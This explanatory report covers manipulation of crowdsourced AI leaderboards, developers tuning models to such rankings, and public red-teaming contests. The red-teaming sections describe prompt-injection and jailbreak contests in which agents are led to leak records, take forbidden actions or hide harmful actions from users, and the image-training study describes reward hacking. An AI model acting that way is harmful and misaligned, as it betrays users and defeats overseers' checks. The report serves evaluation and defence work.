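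**Interface changes** can make it harder for an attacker to find a particular model. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. That would slow down an attacker who is waiting for one model, but it would also push people to vote when they have no opinion. TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, has strict rules. Voters need an account that is at least 30 days old, must listen to enough of each clip, and can't skip. Visitors can type their own sentences, but votes count toward the ranking only when the sentence comes unchanged from the site's own pool, and only the first time someone uses it. This makes strategic prompting very difficult, but it also excludes the fresh questions that make a crowd valuable.

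**Changing how votes are added up** requires nothing extra from voters. Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's voting rule so that wins by highly ranked models count for more. Their preferred version reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination (from 15 places to 8) but slightly increased the average gain (from 2.74 places to 2.81). Even when nobody was cheating, it swapped the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models.

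They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian questions can't dominate the score. But if Scots counted as much as English, an attacker could change the overall score a lot with only a few votes in Scots.

### Certificates for a ranking

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes that a site publish each claim that one model beats another together with the number of fake votes the claim could survive. With at least 95% probability, either the claim is true or the attacker corrupted more votes than the published number. The guarantee holds even if attackers watch the leaderboard and corrupt votes all at once.

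The method works like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on model A in every battle against model B. Each win multiplies her money by 1.1, each loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie changes nothing. If A is no better than B, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If she reaches $1 million, the claim that A is better holds even if 113 of the votes were forged, because each forged vote multiplied her money by at most 1.1 and the genuine votes alone would still have left her with more than $20.

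Changing a real vote does more damage than adding a fake one, because it removes a loss as well as adding a win. It multiplies her money by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so the same claim survives only 53 flipped votes. (The actual method averages over 14 sizes of bet.)

Khosravi and Huo applied this to 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B had met 14,858 times, and the larger model had won 57.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The conclusion that Llama-3-70B had an advantage at some point holds even if 2,056 votes were forged or 1,009 were flipped. The conclusion that it led on average holds even if 1,940 were forged or 957 were flipped.

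The claim that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much weaker. Considered alone, and based on 5,868 battles from the last 120 days of the data, it held up against 53 forged votes or 26 flipped ones. When the researchers made claims about all pairs of models at once, which requires stronger evidence for each, they couldn't certify it at all.

They also simulated attacks on three closely matched pairs of models. After 400 forged votes in a single burst, an ordinary 95% confidence interval, recalculated as the votes came in, wrongly put the weaker model ahead in nearly every run. The certificates made the same mistake in about 1% of runs. But the site has to choose the right certificate, since the one designed for forged votes failed every time the attacker flipped 100 real ones.

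Certificates don't show whether anyone has cheated, so readers still have to judge whether an attacker could have slipped in 53 votes, or 2,056. They also use only direct battles between the two models. This prevents attackers from exploiting votes on other pairs, but it takes more votes than a method that also learns from shared opponents. In simulations without ties or attacks, certifying a 70-point lead with no allowance for fake votes took about 208 direct votes on average, and a 35-point lead took about 807. Arena's top ten are closer together than that, and any two of them may have met only a few hundred times, so the site would have to pair them much more often before it could certify even first place over tenth.

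## How do developers tune their models to a public leaderboard?

Developers can raise a model's rank on a leaderboard without any dishonest votes. They can enter a version made to please the site's visitors, test many versions and publish only the best score, or train the model on the site's votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison (2025) quoted, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

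LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked much lower. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

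Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so it didn't completely hide the difference. But in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena updated its policies to stress fair and reproducible evaluation, and from then on ranked only the unmodified Maverick. Second place may have accurately reflected what voters liked, but it was of little use to anyone choosing a model, because they couldn't get the version that had earned it.

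### Private tests and unequal shares

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, or at its research arm, according to The Logic. The researchers disclose this in the paper and explain that the study grew out of their experience of submitting models.

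The best-known finding concerns selective disclosure, or testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. From January to March 2025, researchers collected 5,864 battles by visiting Arena and asking the models who had made them. (Arena doesn't count such battles.) They found 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Another 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and some of LMArena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT.

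Singh and colleagues never saw the private models' scores, so they established that Meta could pick the best of 27, but not how much it gained by doing so. They also cite as evidence that first place sometimes passed back and forth between Google and OpenAI within days, as in November 2024. This would fit with both companies having several versions ready, but it would also happen if their models were nearly tied.

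A second complaint is that some companies received far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI's 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that 41 models with fully open-source licences had together received 8.9%.

On one day in January 2025, a single unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers sampled, or 34%. The highest daily count for Reka, a small startup, was 5 of 151. Google's figure is also its daily high, and a company with many models has more chances of getting a high count by luck, but that can't explain a tenfold gap.

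Data from Arena helps developers tune their models because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that hosts its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model. If someone else hosts the model, its developer can ask Arena for only 20% of the data.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. These rates are fairly close, so the lack of notice seems a stronger complaint than bias against open models. To show how retirement could distort a ranking, they simulated four models and retired one as the tasks changed, and the order of the other three changed. But the simulation assumed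 a large difference between the two tasks, with one model's chance of beating another falling from 90% to 20%, so it can't be used to estimate how much distortion occurred on the real site.

### How much luck is in the best of 27?

Suppose a company tests 27 copies of the same model. They are equally good, but each score includes some luck from the particular votes it received. With *n* votes against similarly strong opponents, the standard error (the typical size of this luck) is about 347/√n points. If the company keeps the best of *N* copies, its score will on average be too high by

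c × 347/√n

where *c* is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Votes per copy | Standard error | Gain from best of 3 | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

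(Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) in place of *c*. This gives 2.57 for 27 copies, which is nearly 30% too high.)

A confidence interval does not correct for choosing the highest score among several copies of a model. For a single model, a 95% interval lies entirely above the true score only 2.5% of the time. With 27 copies, the chance that the winner's interval does is about 50% (1 − 0.975²⁷ = 0.495).

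Votes cast after the selection reduce the gain from luck, because the new voters have no tendency to favour the copy that was lucky before. If the company chooses its winner after *n* votes and the model then collects *m* more, about n/(n + m) of the original gain remains. A gain of 13 points after 3,000 votes shrinks to 6 after another 3,000, and to little more than 1 when the total reaches 27,000. If the site discarded the earlier votes at release, none of the gain would remain.

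Real variants differ in their true scores, so the top scorer's lead isn't all luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top scorer will appear about 42 points better than the average variant. Around 38 of those points are real, in the sense that Arena's voters would go on preferring it, and the other 4 are luck that will disappear with fresh votes.

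### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's findings and said the company was working with the researchers to correct them. The revised paper answers some of LMArena's points.

The sharpest disagreement was over how much developers gain from private testing. LMArena objected to a chart that showed a gain of 100 points. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that the chart came from drawing random numbers, not from simulating battles, so the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differed. When LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain was about 11 points. The formula above gives 14, and Singh and colleagues' version of it gives 18, so the two sides nearly agree about identical variants.

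In their revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate battles and find a gain of about 50 points from picking the best of 20 different variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 points from ten. A gain of 50 would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. LMArena says that any gain beyond luck has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as a distortion, because a rival who entered only one model had no variants to choose from.

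"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on LMArena itself, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the difference could indeed be due to chance. But a company can exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher of two scores. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, slightly more than chance would usually produce, with nine models between them.

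LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately on Chatbot Arena before it entered models for their study. LMArena promised to say explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

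The argument about open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena put open models' share of the leaderboard's data at 40.9% and complained that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The revised paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%. Singh and colleagues also objected to LMArena showing top models more often. They want it to show whichever pairs would most reduce the uncertainty in the scores, as its founders proposed in 2024.

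LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would label the published score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. The label helps but may not be enough. If a developer picked the best of 27 equal variants after 2,000 votes each, chance would initially raise the chosen variant's score by about 16 points, and half of that gain would remain when the site removed the label, unless it dropped the earlier votes.

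Some scores now carry a warning. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), a copy of the leaderboards from February, labels two of xAI's image models "Prelim". Arena (2026) released the complete history of its leaderboards in April 2026, but that history can't show how many variants a company tried and abandoned, because Arena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models.

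### Training on the votes

Singh and colleagues also tested whether Arena's data could help a developer train a model that scores higher. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with data from Arena battles making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with the 30% mix and 49.9% with the 70% mix.

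The last figure is 112% higher than the first, which is the increase cited in the paper's abstract. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well on this type of prompt. The experiment shows a large effect on a test similar to Arena, and the effect on real votes could be much smaller.

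More direct evidence comes from six researchers at Arena. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes on images, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. They first trained a "reward model" to predict how well an image would do with voters, given its prompt. Then they had FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, generate many pictures for each prompt, and adjusted it to make high-scoring pictures more likely.

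Optimising for the predicted votes alone worked badly. The predicted score kept climbing, but picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best version from this run won only 51% of comparisons with the original when Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged them, and 42% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. With a second open model, Ideogram 4, the figures were 27% and 29%.

Ban and colleagues fixed this by adding other goals. An AI judge used a checklist for each prompt to see whether the picture contained what the user had asked for. If the prompt called for strict adherence, the model also lost credit for adding things. When the researchers examined 205 of the model's failures, they still found two recurring faults: garbled writing in pictures that weren't supposed to have any, and a drift toward photorealism when the user had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built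 a detector for each fault. If a detector fired, the picture lost any credit it had earned for its predicted appeal to voters. Pictures without the fault earned nothing extra, so the model couldn't gain credit by learning to satisfy the detector.

The final model averaged the weights of one version trained with the detectors and one trained without them. It beat the original in 66% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57% according to GPT-5.4. It then scored 1202 ±13 in blind voting by Arena visitors, compared with 1133 ±14 for the original, a 69-point lead that means winning about 60% of votes. The same approach raised Ideogram 4 from 1204 to 1224, the highest score of any open model.

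Arena announced on its blog that the training had pushed FLUX.2-dev to "#2 on the live T2I [text-to-image] leaderboard". By the paper's own figures, the model ranked second among open models only, two points behind the original Ideogram 4. Google's Nano Banana 2 had 1261 points and Seedream 5.0 Pro had 1258. In Arena's 3 June table (Arena, 2026), a score of 1204 ranked ninth.

The study also suggests how much a larger collection of votes helps. An earlier stage of the method won 54% of comparisons with the original when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, and 64% with the full collection. Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes. PickScore, a reward model that anyone can download, gave worse final results than Arena's with Gemini as the judge (63% against 66%) but better results with GPT-5.4 (62% against 57%). Companies with more votes may have an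 advantage, but it was small and inconsistent in this study.

### When is a higher score a real improvement?

Training on votes can make a model more useful as well as raise its Arena score, so it isn't necessarily gaming the test. If visitors prefer pictures that include everything they asked for, users are better off when a model learns to include everything. But the score also rises if visitors prefer emoji and the model learns to add them, which will please some users and annoy others.

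Singh and colleagues argue that their training experiment shows overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of one test. They point out that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most Arena data. But a model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. A better check would have been to show the answers to people who don't use Arena. They should mostly prefer the new model too if the gain came from clearer explanations, but not if it came from habits that only Arena's visitors enjoy.

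The image study leaves the same question open. Its training prompts, votes and final judges all came from Arena, so the 69 points show that Arena's visitors liked the new pictures better, but we can't be sure that a design agency would. The checklist is a reason for optimism, since including what the user asked for is useful almost anywhere. Training on predicted votes alone failed, which is a warning for developers who have only a count of preferences to train on.

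In a project that Arena published in November 2026, AI agents tried out applications that a model had built, and their experience of using them provided the only reward for training. The model gained 50 Arena points even though the developers hadn't trained it on votes. That is better evidence of a real improvement than a gain from training on votes would be.

Even a real improvement can make comparisons misleading. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and only one spends a month adapting its model to Arena's visitors. If the adapted model gains 30 points, it will win 54% of votes against its rival. People who resemble those visitors should probably choose it, but they would be wrong to conclude that its developer is better at building AI.

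### Ranking one's own customers

A high rank is valuable to a developer. In August 2026 Microsoft announced an image model under the headline *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Arena now earns part of its income by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, and developers can most easily act on feedback they receive before a model's release.

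Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies whose debt they rate usually pay for the ratings. Arena could favour a good customer without altering a vote, because it decides how many private variants to accept, how often each model appears, when to retire a model, and which statistical corrections visitors see by default. Singh and colleagues found that large companies got better treatment on several of these. Their data end in April 2025, before Arena began selling evaluations, so they aren't evidence that anyone paid for that treatment.

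Arena is also becoming a developer. Singh and colleagues found several of Arena's systems among the private entries in early 2025. In February 2026 Arena released Max, which uses the site's votes to choose a model for each request. The image study also added models trained by Arena's staff to Arena's leaderboard. A company may rank its own work fairly, but outsiders need to be able to check the ranking.

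In its defence, Arena says that the same rules apply to everyone, that it publishes its policy and data, and that early feedback benefits both developers and the public. Its customers' interests also provide some protection. A laboratory choosing between two unfinished models wants an accurate comparison, because a flattering result could lead it to release the wrong one. And if readers stopped trusting the ranking, first place would lose its value as publicity, and Arena would lose much of its appeal to developers.

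This makes crude rigging unlikely. Small favours are still a concern, because outsiders might not notice them and a few points can decide first place. Singh and colleagues found that Arena's released battle data omits private models, so outsiders can't recompute the scores to find out how many variants a company tested.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many each company can test at a time, for example to three. With 3,000 votes per variant, a limit of three would cut the expected gain from luck from 13 points to 5. Publishing every score would do more, because companies could no longer hide their failures, but some developers might stop bringing unfinished models to the site. Arena could also print the number of variants tested next to each score. Developers would have to disclose much less, and readers could estimate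 how much of a lead might be luck.

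## What can a public red-teaming event show about safety?

A public red-teaming event can prove that a model fails in a particular way, but it can rarely prove that a model is safe. It can show how often a failure happens only if the organisers know how many times people tried and how skilled they were. Most events publish a count of successful attacks, which depends on the prizes, time limit, judges and attackers as well as the model.

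### How the events run

At DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reported that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a US law. Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42% (the slides print 45%). The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

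OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report. The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary requests, so the organisers warned that people may get a false but agreeable answer without meaning to attack anything. The data were much less useful for comparing the eight models, because the conversations were not labelled by company and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra safety layers.

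HackAPrompt, an online contest held the same year, drew many more attempts. About 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts against three models, working through levels of increasing difficulty.

Later organisers recruited in other ways. In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped run the DEF CON event, held an online contest open to US residents aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to take part in a follow-up event at a security conference. Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development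 Authority on a bias challenge covering nine countries and languages.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company whose online platform anyone can join, has run the largest contests since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one series between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was starting its biggest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

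### What the rules reward

People with only 50 minutes tend to pick a challenge they think they can win. At DEF CON 2023, the credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations. Participants could easily tell whether they had succeeded, because a made-up card number either appeared on the screen or didn't. A challenge called "overcorrection", which asked participants to show that a model answered a question inconsistently depending on whether it concerned a minority or a majority group, attracted only 191. The event therefore tested the credit card problem about twelve times as often as this kind of unequal treatment, although nobody had decided that it was that much more important.

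The organisers of the next year's DEF CON event tried to reward better evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The organisers wanted "flaws", meaning systematic gaps between the model's behaviour and its documentation. Most people instead sent ways to get past the model's safeguards, often with a single example. The most common reason for rejecting a report was that it only demonstrated a known type of failure.

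During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single example and a $500 prize for evidence of a systematic failure. So many people submitted single jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that the judges stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer who had relied on such prompts was annoyed, but he switched to systematic evidence and won $2,350, about a third of the total paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping small prizes but limiting them.

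Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer had eight prompts that made OLMo give false legal information, including summaries of laws that didn't exist, along with statistics on how often each prompt worked. The higher standard required much more work, because the judges asked for 20 different prompts before they would consider a top prize. The submission led to a new warning in the model's documentation that its advice can't replace a professional's. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction.

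The judges' ability to grade answers also affects which failures participants look for. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because they had struggled to assess answers in Japanese and Korean. This was reasonable for a small panel with little time, but it removed any reason to look for failures that occur only in other languages. The Singapore challenge avoided the problem by working with partner institutes across the region.

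Some contests reward short prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and let other contestants "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. HackAPrompt also gave more points for shorter prompts. The aim was to encourage new ideas, but a criminal has little reason to care how long an attack is. Contestants also enjoy funny results, even ones that seem harmless. One told Gray Swan about a "very funny" favourite, in which an assistant that was supposed to help with money explained why cereal is a soup.

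Paying for each success encourages people to reuse what works. The clearest evidence comes from software rather than contestants. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model, one producing 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tried new attacks on both. At worst, 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection, and 11 against the other. That gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly contained the same few tricks in different words.

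The wording of the instructions can affect the number of successful attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises in 45 ways, gave them to an AI attacker and recorded 22,500 attacks. The attacker had more successes when the instructions included examples of harm and fewer when they defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific targets both worked better than targets in between. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but organisers who change their instructions between two events should be careful about comparing the results.

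Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the time allowed generally ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A contestant is unlikely to spend that time checking whether a model gives subtly bad advice about a rare disease. It would take a specialist to notice the error, the answer might be wrong only once in a thousand conversations, and the same effort could win several easier prizes. Shea-Blymyer similarly concluded from the legal prompts that lawyers would be the best people to work out how a model's legal advice might go wrong.

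### The Gray Swan contest of 2025

The best-documented contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan organised it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and several AI companies helped sponsor it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules.

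The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, and the organisers hid the models' names. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, rules and an outcome that the contestants had to bring about. In one, a medical clerk must not reveal another patient's records, and in another, a scheduling assistant must not delete the user's whole calendar. The scenarios covered leaks of confidential information, goals that conflicted with the agent's guidelines, prohibited content and prohibited actions. New scenarios appeared each week. A prize pool of $171,800 rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

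Software did most of the judging. For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a forbidden action, such as looking up the wrong patient. For others, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Some scenarios used both methods. A contestant who disagreed with a rejection could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI.

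When Zou and colleagues checked a sample of successes by hand, they found some that met the letter of the rules but not their purpose. In one scenario, contestants had to get an agent to write in French, which its rules forbade, and one contestant got credit for an answer that repeated "week-end" 100 times. Another scenario required an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, and some contestants won by convincing it that the price was legal. The appeals process probably inflated the number of successes, because contestants appealed rejections they thought were unfair, but nobody had a reason to appeal an undeserved success.

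The judges accepted more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model broke the rules in every scenario. With so many attempts, this would have been hard to avoid. Spread evenly, 1.8 million attempts come to about 1,860 for each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario. If every attempt had just a 0.5% chance of working, the probability that a model would resist all 1,860 in a given scenario would be 0.995^1860, or about 1 in 11,000. An agent that resists 99.5% of attempts and one that resists 80% would therefore both count as broken.

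The success rate is more informative, but it depends on what counts as an attempt. The paper's totals work out to one violation per 29 attempts, or 3.4%. In a talk later that year, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said it was one in 25 chats. The paper also reports an average of 12.7%, but that is a share of user sessions, and one session can presumably include several attempts.

Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They succeeded in 5.7% of sessions in which they addressed the agent directly. The gap was largest for prohibited actions (36.8% against 4.2%). These results are a good reason to worry about agents that read untrusted material. However, each of the paper's example scenarios uses only one of the two routes, so part of the gap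 may come from which tasks the organisers assigned to each route.

Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models. Robustness was only weakly related to a model's general capability. GPT-4.5, for example, was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Zou and colleagues warn that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3, which was added late, may be too high because the contestants had already spent weeks practising on other models.

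When attacks that had worked on one model were tried on others, those that had beaten the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One lightly adapted attack succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A company therefore can't assume that an attack on a competitor's model won't work on its own. Thousands of recorded successes may also come from a much smaller number of ideas.

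### Turning attacks into a benchmark

Zou and colleagues used the contest to build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They removed doubtful successes with a stricter judge and then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which produced 4,700 attacks. They ran these against 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten.

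A benchmark like this tests every model against the same attacks, which fixes one of the contest's main problems. It is also cheaper, since Zou and colleagues spent on the order of $1,000 to run the transfer experiments, compared with $171,800 in prizes for the contest. But these rates don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed, because the collection includes only attacks that have already worked on at least one model.

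*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which Gray Swan ran with the same approach in late 2025. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. The researchers used 2,679 of the successful attacks as a benchmark. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus.

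Collecting attacks in this way puts the models that took part at a disadvantage. About 67 of the benchmark's attacks, or 2.5%, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Contestants had developed 44 of the benchmark's attacks on Opus itself, and these worked again at least half the time, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been at most about 1.7%. An equally robust model released the following month would have had a lower rate than Opus because nobody had attacked it during the contest.

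This is too small to explain the largest differences. Of the attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. Even if all 344 attacks taken from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, about 37% of the rest would still have worked.

A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date, because developers can train their models to resist it and attackers will think of new ones. Zou and colleagues planned to keep ART's leaderboard private and to update it with attacks from later contests.

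### What a count can prove

One genuinely successful attack proves that a model can fail. If an agent reveals another patient's records once, the claim that it never does so is false, no matter how many people tried or how they were chosen. The attack may still be hard to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on the same model, and they had too many submissions to test each one more than once during the contest. Gray Swan later ran a contest in which an attack had to succeed in several test cases, and about 7% of submissions did.

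Comparing models requires more than a count. Suppose an event reports these results for three models:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 400 | 1% |
| B | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| C | 300 | 0 | 0% |

Each attempt on model B was three times as likely to work as an attempt on model A. But contestants attacked A, which comes from a famous company, eight times as often as B, so a headline about the number of successful attacks would make A look least safe.

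C's clean record is also weak evidence. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

p = 3/n

When every attack in a test fails, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 divided by the number of independent attempts. For C, that is 3/300, or 1%, so C may be no safer than A. If 10,000 independent attempts had failed, the limit would be 0.03%, a rate that would still produce about 300 successes in a million attacks.

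Red-teaming attempts are rarely independent. If someone sends 1,000 versions of the same bad idea, the last 999 add little information. In the second Gray Swan contest, 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity, or nearly 4,800 attempts each. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts on agents with tools succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That narrow interval makes sense only if each of about 90,000 attempts counts as separate evidence. The true uncertainty must be larger, because the result depends heavily on what a few dozen people decided to try.

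The attackers' skill can also distort the rates. Suppose that models D and E are equally robust, and that experts succeed in 5% of attempts on either model and beginners in 0.5%. If experts make 80% of the attempts on D but 20% of those on E, the success rate will be 4.1% for D and 1.4% for E. D would look almost three times as vulnerable, even if the number of attempts on each model were the same.

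The second Gray Swan contest was better designed for comparing models. Each participant saw the models under different random names and in a different order, so the famous ones didn't attract extra attacks. Most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

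Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly easier to attack in these scenarios, because the mix of attackers would have to be implausibly uneven to produce a seventeenfold difference. Smaller differences are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.3%, but the organisers had turned off thinking for Sonnet and not for Haiku. Three other models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst.

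The success rate also depends on the denominator. Contestants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgment. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A reader who compared the rate per attempt in one contest with the rate per submission in another could easily and wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as vulnerable.

The rates don't describe the products people use, either. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them put around their models. They also let the attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they needed to trigger, which real attackers usually can't see. They therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, and warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

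### The case for the events

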